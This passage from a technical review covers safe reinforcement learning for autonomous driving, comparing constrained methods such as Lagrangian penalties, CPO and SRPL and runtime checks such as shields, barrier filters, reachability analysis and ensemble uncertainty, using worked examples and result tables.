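Retraining on found failures usually leaves safety as one term in the reward, so enough progress can outweigh a crash. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead sets a limit, κ, on the average cost of safety violations. The two best-known ways to solve it are adjusting a penalty until the agent meets the limit and restricting each policy update.

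### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one objective,

L(π, λ) = Jᴿ(π) − λ( Jᶜ(π) − κ ),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( Jᶜ(π) − κ ) ),

where η is a step size. Suppose κ is 0.05 and η is 5. If the latest batch of driving had an average cost of 0.25, λ rises by 1. If the average was 0.03, λ falls by 0.1. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right crash penalty in advance, although they still have to choose the limit.

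The multiplier lags behind changes in the agent's driving. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. The multiplier can also keep rising after the driving has started to improve, then fall too far, so the cost swings around the limit. A common variant, the PID Lagrangian, dampens these swings by also responding to how fast the cost is changing.

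Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compared SAC with a Lagrangian version of it in SUMO, a traffic simulator. On the hardest route, which combined junctions, a roundabout and a highway, SAC averaged 556 collisions over 2,000 training episodes and the Lagrangian version 454. After training, SAC collided in 24% of tests on that route and the Lagrangian version in 17%, which is still far from safe. Hu and colleagues explain that constrained methods rarely reach zero violations because accidents become rarer as driving improves, which makes the cost signal sparse.

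### Restricting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced, tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. Let Δθ be the change in the network's parameters. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, CPO solves

maximise gᵀΔθ, subject to Jᶜ(π_old) + bᵀΔθ ≤ κ and ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

Here g and b are estimates of how the reward and the cost respond to each parameter, and H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. CPO picks the small parameter change that should raise the reward most while keeping the cost below the limit. The estimates are reliable only close to the old policy, so CPO checks each proposed step and shortens it if necessary.

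Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one such update can exceed the limit:

Jᶜ(π_new) ≤ κ + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14. In practice, CPO's safety therefore depends on good estimates, and Hu and colleagues describe it as sensitive to errors in them.

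### What a limit on the average allows

Both methods limit Jᶜ, which is an average over the training distribution. Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is 0.05 and that 99% of training scenarios have a cost of 0.01 each. The other 1% are dangerous and have a cost of 2, the cost assigned to a single crash in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's experiments. The average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.03, so the policy meets the limit even though it crashes in every dangerous scenario. The same policy exceeds the limit once more than about 2% of scenarios are dangerous. In a city where 10% are dangerous, its average cost is 0.21, about four times the limit.

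The trained policy does not respond to this change, because the multiplier λ is used only during training. Training may not fix the dangerous 1% either. The average of 0.03 is already below the limit of 0.05, so λ falls towards zero and the agent loses its incentive to avoid those crashes. It may even learn to make more progress by crashing more often, until the average reaches the limit.

A limit can still work better than a fixed penalty, as it did on new maps in PGDrive. *TRC* (2023) uses a stricter kind of limit that would reject the example policy. It constrains the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a given share of the worst outcomes. The example policy averages about 0.41 over the worst 5% of scenarios, so it fails. But the worst 5% of the training scenarios may contain nothing like the new city.

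An average over whole drives also gives little information about any single moment. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) objected to Lagrangian methods for this reason in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, and instead restricted the actions the agent could take as it learned.

### Predicting the steps to a violation

Keswani and Bhattacharyya gave constrained agents an extra input that estimates how soon the next violation will come. The method, Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL), had already worked in simpler benchmarks. The estimate comes from a second network, the steps-to-cost model, which predicts the number of time steps until the car next hits something or leaves the road. It divides the next 60 steps into 30 two-step bins and gives a probability for each.

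The model learns from hindsight. After each training drive, the program works backwards from any violation and labels the steps before it. If the car crashed at step 100, step 90 gets a label of 10 steps and step 80 a label of 20. Steps with no violation ahead of them go into the last bin. The model S learns to predict the correct bin y from the state s by minimising

−E[ ln S(y | s) ]

over a store of past driving. The policy then receives the usual observation together with the 30 probabilities. The constraint and the learning algorithm stay the same. One crash provides labels for up to 60 earlier steps, so the model should learn more from each crash than the cost signal alone would teach.

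Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested five constrained algorithms with and without SRPL: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, TRPO-PID, OnCRPO and P3O. TRPO-PID combines small policy updates with the damped multiplier. OnCRPO raises the reward while the agent meets the limit and lowers the cost when it doesn't. P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the limit to PPO's objective. The researchers drew 5,000 training and 1,000 validation scenarios from the Waymo dataset, and the same numbers from nuPlan's Boston recordings. The table shows each result without SRPL, then with it.

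| Algorithm | Waymo: success | Waymo: cost | nuPlan: success | nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

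On Waymo, SRPL lowered the cost for four of the five algorithms, and PPO-Lagrangian also succeeded more often. CPO became safer but reached its destination less often. On nuPlan, SRPL roughly doubled the cost for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. Only P3O had both a lower cost and a higher success rate on both datasets.

Many of these differences are statistically significant, but the tests compared results across 1,000 scenarios, and each algorithm had only four training runs. The tests therefore show that the trained agents differ, and are weaker evidence that new training runs would produce the same ranking.

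The average cost also doesn't show how unevenly violations are spread across scenarios. On Waymo, PPO-Lagrangian without SRPL had a mean cost of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 8.03. Cost can't be negative, so a small share of scenarios must account for most of the total, much as in the invented example.

None of the agents was a good driver by current standards. Replaying the recorded human drives gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, and the best agent's cost was at least seven times as high. Each agent trained for 3.84 million steps, or about 107 hours of driving at ten steps a second, which PufferDrive can simulate in 13 seconds. Better-trained agents might gain less from SRPL, or gain in different ways.

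### Moving between Waymo and nuPlan

Keswani and Bhattacharyya then tested the agents on the dataset they had not trained on. The table again shows results without SRPL, then with it.

| Algorithm | nuPlan to Waymo: success | nuPlan to Waymo: cost | Waymo to nuPlan: success | Waymo to nuPlan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.75 → 0.60 | 3.49 → 1.45 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 2.85 → 1.61 |
| CPO | 0.76 → 0.72 | 2.12 → 2.63 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 2.13 → 0.86 |
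| TRPO-PID | 0.42 → 0.69 | 2.95 → 5.43 | 0.56 → 0.65 | 9.70 → 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 0.90 → 0.71 | 7.61 → 3.81 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 2.50 → 4.56 |
| P3O | 0.74 → 0.92 | 2.22 → 2.68 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 3.23 → 1.79 |

Agents trained under an explicit safety constraint were less safe on a dataset they had not trained on. Without SRPL, agents tested on Waymo had a mean cost of 1.95 if they had trained on Waymo and 3.68 if they had trained on nuPlan. On nuPlan, the mean cost was 2.42 for agents trained on nuPlan and 4.08 for those trained on Waymo. Changing only the source of the training roads and traffic thus raised the mean cost by about 89% on Waymo and 69% on nuPlan.

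SRPL did not consistently improve transfer. In the ten transfer comparisons, it improved both success and cost twice, for CPO and TRPO-PID going from Waymo to nuPlan, and made both worse once, for CPO going from nuPlan to Waymo. In the other seven, one measure improved and the other got worse. Keswani and Bhattacharyya correctly conclude that SRPL improves generalisation in several cases, but a trade-off between safety and progress was more common.

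CPO trained on Waymo with SRPL was the clearest success. On nuPlan, it had a cost of 0.86 and a success rate of 0.83, better than the same method trained on nuPlan itself (1.33 and 0.78). Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that Waymo prepares agents better because it is more varied. Its scenarios average 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan, and have longer routes with more intersections. This fits the evidence for wider training, but two datasets are too few to establish the cause, and the nuPlan scenarios had almost twice as many pedestrians.

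The success rate needs to be read alongside the cost because it counts only arrival, so an agent can hit things on the way and still score well. Among the five algorithms transferred from nuPlan to Waymo without SRPL, OnCRPO had the highest success rate, reaching its destination in 90% of scenarios, but also by far the highest cost, at 7.61. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend plain OnCRPO when success rate is the priority, but this result makes it a poor choice for unfamiliar roads.

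### Noise in the sensors

SRPL did better when the researchers disturbed the sensors but left the roads unchanged. They added Gaussian noise to the simulated lidar of agents trained on Waymo and ran 500 Waymo scenarios at each noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise without SRPL, but stayed below 3 at every level tested with it. The other algorithms also had lower costs and higher rewards with SRPL at low to moderate noise, so they didn't stay safe merely by stopping.

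Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the policy's actions with clean and noisy sensor readings. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the sensor's range, or 5 metres, changed the actions of plain CPO much more than those of CPO with SRPL. At 1%, or half a metre, the difference was small. The predicted time to a violation seems to make the policy less sensitive to noise, which is a little surprising because the steps-to-cost model receives the same noisy readings. Independent random errors may partly cancel out in its prediction. The experiment did not test errors that distort many readings in the same direction, which rain or fog can cause.

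### Constraints that assume the worst

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, built disturbed observations into the constraint itself. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions the policy might choose in state s if its observation were wrong by up to a fixed amount. Their method learns a worst-case cost,

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over a′ in Ω(s′),

and keeps this below the limit instead of the ordinary expected cost. For example, a policy might brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead but drive on if the distance reads 23 metres. With accurate sensors it never hits anybody. If the reading can be 3 metres out, Ω contains both actions, and the worst-case cost includes the crash.

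The method targets disturbances that build up over time, such as glare that gets stronger until a camera can no longer detect the lane markings. Each change in the disturbance has a limit, which grows with the size of earlier disturbances. Two more constraints keep the agent's rewards from following a pattern that an attacker could exploit.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simple tasks, in which a simulated ball or car circles a zone or runs between two boundaries. They compared it with an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent under an attack that builds up over time. The method reduced the car's average cost from 30.8 to 0.2 when it ran between boundaries, but only from 2.7 to 2.4 when it circled. It reduced the ball's average cost from 75.4 to 3.8 in one task and from 241.5 to 1.6 in the other. Without an attack, the robust agents earned 7% to 17% less reward than the ordinary ones.

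TCRL's protection against one attack did not fully carry over to another, which alters each observation to raise the expected cost. Under this second attack, TCRL had much lower costs than the ordinary agent, but in all four tasks its costs were higher than those of agents trained against that attack.

None of these tests had roads or traffic, so they aren't evidence about held-out driving scenarios. The worst case covers only errors in what the agent observes. The method learns from the training tasks how the world responds, so its worst-case cost would not include an unfamiliar driver who refuses to yield.

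### Constraints that change with the scene

A fixed cost rule can treat two situations alike when one is much more dangerous. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, give the example of a neighbouring car that is about to turn across the agent's path. Their remedy is a cost that depends on what the agent expects to happen next. Several learned models predict the next few seconds after each possible action, and the system calculates

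F = β · p + (1 − β) · σ,

where p is the predicted collision risk, σ is the spread of the predicted states, and β sets the balance. Rong and colleagues call F "fear". They combine it with a learned long-term cost to get Ψ, then shift the policy towards actions with a good balance of reward and risk:

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( (Q − λΨ)/η ),

where Q is the expected reward and η controls the size of the shift. Suppose turning is worth 1 and waiting 0.5, the policy favours neither, λ is 2 and η is 0.5. If Ψ is 0.6 for turning and 0.1 for waiting, the probability of waiting rises to 73%. If the other car stays in its lane and Ψ is 0.1 for both, the probability of turning rises to 73%. The limit is the same in both scenes, but the cost of turning has changed. In emergencies, a second policy takes over and limits acceleration directly.

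Removing the scene-dependent cost from the ordinary driving policy lowered its success rate from 97.3% to 93.6% at a SUMO intersection, and from 97.8% to 96.7% at a simpler one. The cost therefore seems to help, but Rong and colleagues calculated these rates from the training episodes. They also ran a stress test with six intersections in a row and varying traffic, but the agent trained there too. They did not test the agent on held-out scenarios, which is a serious gap for a method meant to adapt to new scenes.

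The risk score also depends on models that learned from the same traffic. It averages the models' predicted spreads but doesn't measure how much the models disagree, which is a more direct sign that a scene is unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues include disagreement in the risk that their own system constrains. In the SUMO tests on the long route, their system collided in 5% of episodes, compared with 17% for the Lagrangian version of SAC. But uncertainty has a weight of only 0.1 in their risk score, and the limit is 0.5. Both parts of the score run from 0 to 1, so even maximum uncertainty could not push the score over the limit unless the predicted cost was already above 0.44.

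A fairer test of adaptive constraints would change the conditions after training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) does this in a simulated highway merge by varying traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, with some changes that never occur in training. The comparison includes agents with a fixed constraint and agents with none.

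Another approach learns the constraint from human driving. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score how unlike human driving each movement is, using one set of drone recordings from inD, a dataset of German intersections. A planner then had to keep the score below a threshold. They also tested the method on unfamiliar road types, using highway and roundabout recordings, and report no violations of the learned constraint. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the planner enforces the same score that the test measures. None of the study's eight metrics counts collisions.

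### When constraints make agents too cautious

An agent can meet a limit on collisions simply by driving less. In the invented city, 10% of scenarios are dangerous and driving in all scenarios has an average cost of 0.21. Suppose an agent retrains there under a limit of 0.05 but doesn't learn to handle the dangerous scenarios. If it can't tell which they are, it has to stay parked in about 76% of all scenarios, since 0.24 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05. If it can recognise them, it only has to stay parked in 8%. How much progress the agent loses under the constraint therefore depends heavily on how well it recognises danger, which is a good reason to give it a prediction of the next violation.

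The results for PPO-Lagrangian were less encouraging. Going from nuPlan to Waymo, SRPL cut its cost by 58%, but the share of the route it covered fell from 73% to 37%. Going from Waymo to nuPlan, the cost fell by 44% and the share covered fell from 74% to 52%. Cost divided by distance, a rough measure of how carefully the agents drove, fell by only about 20% in each direction, so most of the reduction came from driving less. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend this combination for safety-critical use because its cost fell in every test. However, its success rate also fell in three of the four tests.

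They suggest that early crashes may make agents reluctant to explore, and that this reluctance persists after the agents could have learned to drive better. They also found that CPO tended to become too conservative with SRPL, perhaps because CPO already updates its policy in small steps. But the combination improved both safety and success in the transfer from Waymo to nuPlan.

Hu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an earlier constrained method, FNI-RL, which they tested in CARLA on a left turn with pedestrians and on a highway with sudden stops and cut-ins. It often succeeded in the left turn but drove slowly in both tests. Their own system had higher success rates and gave up less speed, so a constraint doesn't have to make a car slow.

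*Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off for agents that are penalised whenever they choose an action that fails a safety check. A large penalty encourages conservative driving, while a small one produces faster driving with more interventions by the check. Because the check is based on worst-case assumptions about other road users, the agents tended towards one extreme or the other. A penalty of 1 gave a reasonable balance in the traffic for which it was chosen, but busier or more aggressive traffic could shift that balance.

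## Checking actions while driving: shields, fallback planners and uncertainty estimates

Safety limits that apply only during training can't stop a dangerous action on the road, so engineers add checks that run while the car drives. Shields, which some hierarchical agents also use, check each action before the car carries it out. A switching rule passes control between a learned policy and a hand-written planner. An uncertainty estimate measures how unfamiliar the situation is, so that the car can drive more carefully or hand over control. None of these checks requires retraining the policy, but each relies on assumptions that can fail in a new situation.

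### How a shield judges an action

A shield needs the proposed action, the current positions and speeds, and a model of how the car and other road users will move. Model predictive shielding, one of the simplest designs, simulates the proposed action for one step, then a backup manoeuvre from there, such as braking to a standstill. The car takes the proposed action if the backup would be safe, and otherwise starts the backup manoeuvre immediately. The car therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as it had one at the start and the model is right.

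A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. It is a safety margin h(x), calculated from the state x, which is zero or more when the car is safe. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, give the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −λ h(xₖ), with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

The margin h may shrink by at most a fraction λ of its current value in each step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. In continuous time the condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter applies the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed.

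Suppose, as an invented example, that a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary lorry 20 metres ahead. Let the margin be the gap minus the stopping distance,

h = d − v²/2b,

where d is the gap, v the speed and b the strongest braking. If b is 8 m/s², the car stops in about 14 metres and the margin is 5.9 metres. With λ = 0.2, the margin must still be at least 4.75 metres after the next tenth of a second. Holding the speed would reduce it to 4.4 metres, so the filter changes the action to gentle braking of about 1.7 m/s².

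On a wet road, the same car may brake at only 4 m/s². It then needs 28 metres to stop, so the true margin is −8 metres. Even if the car braked as hard as it could from that moment, it would hit the lorry at about 8 m/s. The shield allows gentle braking because its calculation, though otherwise correct, still uses the dry-road figure.

### Reachability and the cost of assuming the wrong grip

Reachability analysis works out in advance which states are already lost, meaning that no steering or braking could prevent a violation. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used it to keep a car on a track. Their measure of safety, ℓ, is the distance from the centre of the car to the nearest track edge. The value of a state z is

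V(z) = max over controls of min over disturbances of min over time of ℓ(zₜ).

This is the smallest distance to the edge that the car would reach if it drove as well as possible while disturbances pushed it as badly as possible. A car can be a metre from the edge and still have a negative value, because it is moving outwards too fast to turn back in time. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the period, using

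V(z, k) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of min over d of V(z′, k + 1) },

where u is the control, d the disturbance and z′ the next state.

Calculating V exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables describing the car grows. Sahin and colleagues used eight variables and trained a neural network to approximate V over 12 seconds. Because V is approximate, their filter has no formal proof of safety. While the car is driving, the filter tests 129 possible commands against a barrier condition on V and picks the acceptable one closest to the agent's original command. If none passes, a learned recovery policy takes over.

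The network receives the shape of the track edges and an assumed friction coefficient, roughly the maximum grip force divided by the car's weight. Sahin and colleagues varied the true and assumed friction separately and ran 30 simulated trials for each combination. They filtered a deliberately bad hand-written controller that left the track in every trial without the filter.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Trials in which the car left the track (%) |
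|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17 |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40 |

Overestimating the grip was most dangerous on slippery roads. But underestimating it also made the car leave the track, because the commands the filter chose for a slippery road were sometimes wrong for a road with more grip. A designer therefore can't make this filter safe simply by assuming that every road is slippery. Errors of about 0.1 in either direction did no harm.

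New track layouts caused much less trouble. With the correct friction, the filter kept the car on the track in every trial on 11 layouts that the network had not trained on. It also intervened about as often as filters built for each of those layouts. The difference makes sense because the filter receives the track edges as input but relies on a friction value that someone has to supply.

Sahin and colleagues then tested the filter on a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to force it off the course. The car's centre stayed within the course in every session. The assumed friction ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, which was within the range that had been safe in simulation, and the actual value was about 0.92. All the sessions were on dry pavement. The course had no other traffic, so the tests did not assess collisions with other drivers.

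### Looking ahead to a full stop

Sometimes no action available to the car can satisfy a barrier condition. Suppose the margin is just the distance between two vehicles. Braking reduces the speed first and affects the distance only later, so if the vehicles are closing quickly, even full braking may not slow the loss of distance enough in the next step. The filter's guarantee then no longer holds.

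Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solved this by calculating the margin over a longer prediction. At every step, their filter simulates all the vehicles braking to a standstill along their routes. It takes B, the smallest clearance in that simulation after subtracting a small required gap, and demands that

B(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) B(xₖ).

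Starting the predicted braking always satisfies this condition, so the filter never runs out of allowed actions as long as its assumptions hold.

The researchers tested several filters on ten reinforcement learning policies that had not finished training and often collided. Each policy drove on two maps, a German roundabout and an intersection, and had trained on one of them. The table gives the results of 60 one-minute simulations per filter.

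| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best one-step barrier filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Barrier with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Barrier with look-ahead to a full stop | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

When a one-step filter was used, every collision followed a step in which no action met the filter's condition. Model predictive shielding was just as safe as the new filter but switched to its braking manoeuvre 20 times as often, because it either accepts an action unchanged or replaces it completely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews these methods and compares them by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive.

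The same study gives a reason to use a filter even with a well-trained policy. Xu and colleagues also trained policies with a reward based on the braking prediction. Without a filter, these policies had 0.05 collisions per km on their training map and 0.59 on the other map. What they learned about avoiding collisions only partly carried over to the new map, while the filter's calculation applied to both.

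But the filter assumes that every vehicle is automated, cooperates, and shares its position and route without delay. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, the filtered policies drove 115 km without a collision, but they had replaced all 1,264 human drivers. They had an even chance of entering when the next circulating car was 1.39 seconds away, compared with 3.89 seconds for human drivers. In one example, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let the entering car in. If a person had been driving the circulating car and had not expected to give way, the gap approved by the filter could have been far too small.

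### Switching between a rule-based and a learned planner

A shield usually relies on a simple manoeuvre such as braking. A driving system can instead keep two complete planners and choose between them. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the rule-based planner PDM, which did well in routine driving, with their own more assertive policy, trained through self-play with PPO.

At every step, the hybrid planner predicts that each nearby vehicle will keep its current velocity for four seconds. PDM then scores its 15 proposals for following the lane on safety, progress and comfort. A proposal scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress. If any proposal scores above zero, the car follows the best one.

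If all 15 score zero, the planner uses the PPO policy for that step. It takes the policy's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second against the same predictions, and carries out the one with the highest score, even if all eight lead to a predicted collision.

The table compares PPO alone (first number in each cell) with the hybrid (second number) on Interactive1k, the benchmark's set of difficult scenes. As before, the collision and goal rates come from a breakdown with slightly different scores.

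| Other traffic | Score | At-fault collisions (%) | Reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 45.08 → 57.10 | 4.0 → 0.8 | 80.2 → 76.7 |
| Copies of PPO | 59.45 → 73.98 | 0.5 → 0.3 | 96.9 → 95.3 |
| SMART | 47.23 → 62.90 | 4.6 → 2.3 | 81.5 → 84.0 |
| Log replay | 37.07 → 52.37 | 21.2 → 11.5 | 63.7 → 70.2 |
| Aggressive | 46.47 → 53.21 | 3.6 → 1.9 | 79.3 → 73.9 |
| Normal | 42.57 → 46.98 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 73.7 → 67.1 |
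| Cautious | 40.14 → 39.10 | 5.1 → 3.6 | 69.6 → 60.1 |
| Mixed styles | 42.57 → 44.88 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 73.3 → 65.0 |

At-fault collisions fell in all eight kinds of traffic, which is the best argument for the design. The higher score is less direct evidence of safety. Among IDM cars, the hybrid reached its goal slightly less often than PPO alone, but it scored 12 points higher because it also drove more smoothly and stayed closer to the middle of its lane.

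The hybrid clearly did not help in cautious traffic as it did elsewhere. It caused fewer collisions but left the road in 3.9% of scenes, up from 2.3%, so collisions and road departures together were about as common as before. It also reached its goal much less often. Its score fell from 40.14 to 39.10, but that drop is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 2.62 and 4.67 across three training runs.

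The constant-velocity predictions may be part of the reason. If a car travelling at 10 m/s starts braking at 5 m/s² to let the agent through, it stops after 10 metres, but the four-second prediction puts it 40 metres down the road, perhaps across the agent's path. The planner then rejects the gap that the other driver is opening. The opposite error is more dangerous. A car that has stopped at a junction has zero velocity, so it is predicted to stay there even if it is about to pull out.

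When Distelzweig and colleagues varied how far ahead they simulated the PPO actions, scores on Interactive1k were highest for short predictions and declined gradually beyond one second. They attribute the decline to overcaution, because the predicted vehicles never react to the agent. But a one-second check can miss a crash that the agent must brake earlier to avoid, as in Huang's system. Predicting other drivers' reactions might allow a longer check, although the driver model could also be wrong in unfamiliar traffic.

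In nuPlan's simulator, the team had to leave out the one-second check because simulation was too slow. The hybrid scored 92.49 on the routine Val14 scenes and 43.24 on the difficult interPlan scenes, both only slightly higher than the better of its two parts. On interPlan, it scored 97.5 for avoiding collisions, compared with 91.25 for PDM and 90 for PPO. But it covered only about 44% of its route on average, like PDM, while PPO covered 70%.

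### Screening a list of plans

A planner can also produce several complete plans and let a separate component discard the dangerous ones. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, PlusAI, a company that develops self-driving lorries, says its planner generates several trajectories and a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and other basic violations before the lorry commits to one. The company gives no test results for Guardrails, so its account doesn't show how well the layer works.

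In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) tested a similar idea on a planner trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. Their system takes the planner's three preferred trajectories and creates variants of the first by changing its heading and speed by 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It then scores all the trajectories using the map and the predicted movements of other road users, and picks the safest. They also penalised unsafe plans during training, so the results show the combined effect of both changes.

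Of 12,146 test scenes, the number with a score of zero fell from 653 to 340. A zero means the planned path caused a collision, left the road or went in the wrong direction. Scenes in which the car left the road fell from 448 to 154, which can account for nearly all the improvement. The benchmark's measure of avoiding collisions barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. The map reliably shows where the road is, but avoiding a collision depends on predicting what other people will do. Screening also can't help if every trajectory on the list is bad.

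### Measuring what the policy has not learned

Shields and planners check a particular action, while an uncertainty estimate measures whether the policy has enough experience to choose well. The relevant kind is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from events that stay unpredictable however much the agent trains, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out.

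The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree in situations that all of them have practised. Elsewhere, nothing in training has forced them to agree. For N networks that each estimate the value Qₙ of taking action a in state s, a simple measure is the standard deviation

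σ(s, a) = √( (1/N) Σₙ (Qₙ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))² ),

where Q̄ is their average. Suppose five networks estimate the value of turning left as 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.06. At a strange junction, they might give 0.9, −0.4, 0.6, −1.1 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.3, the car would turn at the first junction and use its fallback at the second.

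Networks with the same design may still make the same prediction about a situation none of them encountered in training. Li, Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a second network with fixed random weights to each member of the ensemble. During training, each member learns to cancel out its random network's output in familiar situations. That output remains in unfamiliar situations, which makes the members' predictions more likely to differ.

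Other ways of estimating uncertainty take less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several output heads that share most of one network and measures how far apart their predicted distributions of future reward are. However, if the shared part discards an unusual detail, that detail cannot make their predictions differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and treats the variation in the results as uncertainty.

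In 2020, Hoel and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks for simulated highway driving and used their disagreement as an estimate of uncertainty. When the networks disagreed too much, the agent chose a safe action. Dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning, introduced in 2023, kept an existing driving policy as the default and used the learned policy only where there was enough confidence that it would do better.

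*SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots in the real world, uses separate thresholds for danger and unfamiliarity. A recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk of an action is too high or if the estimate of that risk is too uncertain. It returns control once the main policy's proposed actions are within both limits. The thresholds come from recorded data that the networks did not train on. This is a sensible way to control false alarms in familiar conditions, but it can't measure how many dangers the system would miss in conditions absent from the recordings.

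### Confident errors and false alarms

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how well uncertainty predicts failure. They used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty of a self-play policy in 10,000 Waymo scenes that it had not trained on, and sorted about 113,000 drives into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The policy collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives in the least uncertain group and 14.96% in the most uncertain group.

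Uncertainty is therefore a useful warning, but the same numbers show that it is hard to use for deciding when the fallback should take over. If the car called its fallback in the most uncertain tenth of drives, about 85% of these alarms would be false, because the policy would have finished safely. The rates for the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6% over all drives, so the alarms would catch roughly 40% of failures. Lowering the threshold would catch more failures but cause more false alarms.

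The missed failures include confident errors, in which all the networks agree on a wrong answer. The shortcuts that driving policies learn would likely cause such errors. If every network in an ensemble has learned that oncoming cars yield, they will all give a high value to turning in front of one, and their disagreement will be close to zero. Adding networks would not help, because they would all learn from the same traffic. Ensembles reveal gaps in the training data more reliably than they reveal patterns in it that don't hold elsewhere.

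Marvi and colleagues also converted the uncertainty into a probability of failure, which was close to the observed failure rate on average. But the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, and copies of the policy drove all the cars. A probability that is accurate in those scenes may be far too low in another city. Sorting whole drives also doesn't show whether the uncertainty rose early enough for the car to react.

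The uncertainty estimate may be more useful in training. Marvi and colleagues rewarded half of the simulated drivers for making their neighbours more uncertain, which forced the other half to practise in confusing situations. Without further training, the resulting policy reached its goal in 93.1% of scenes from Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, compared with 89.3% for a policy trained with ordinary self-play. Its collision rate was no lower, at 9.8% compared with 9.7% for ordinary self-play.

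### One reliability signal for several parts of the agent

*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Borhan, Raza and colleagues, 2026) also uses uncertainty mainly to train a better driver. It combines the noise in the agent's observations with the disagreement among an ensemble of value estimates, and uses the result in several parts of the system. Road users that the agent observes unreliably have less influence on its decisions, and the reward favours states the agent can observe well. When the agent moves to a new town, training is designed to preserve its pattern of confidence as well as its actions.

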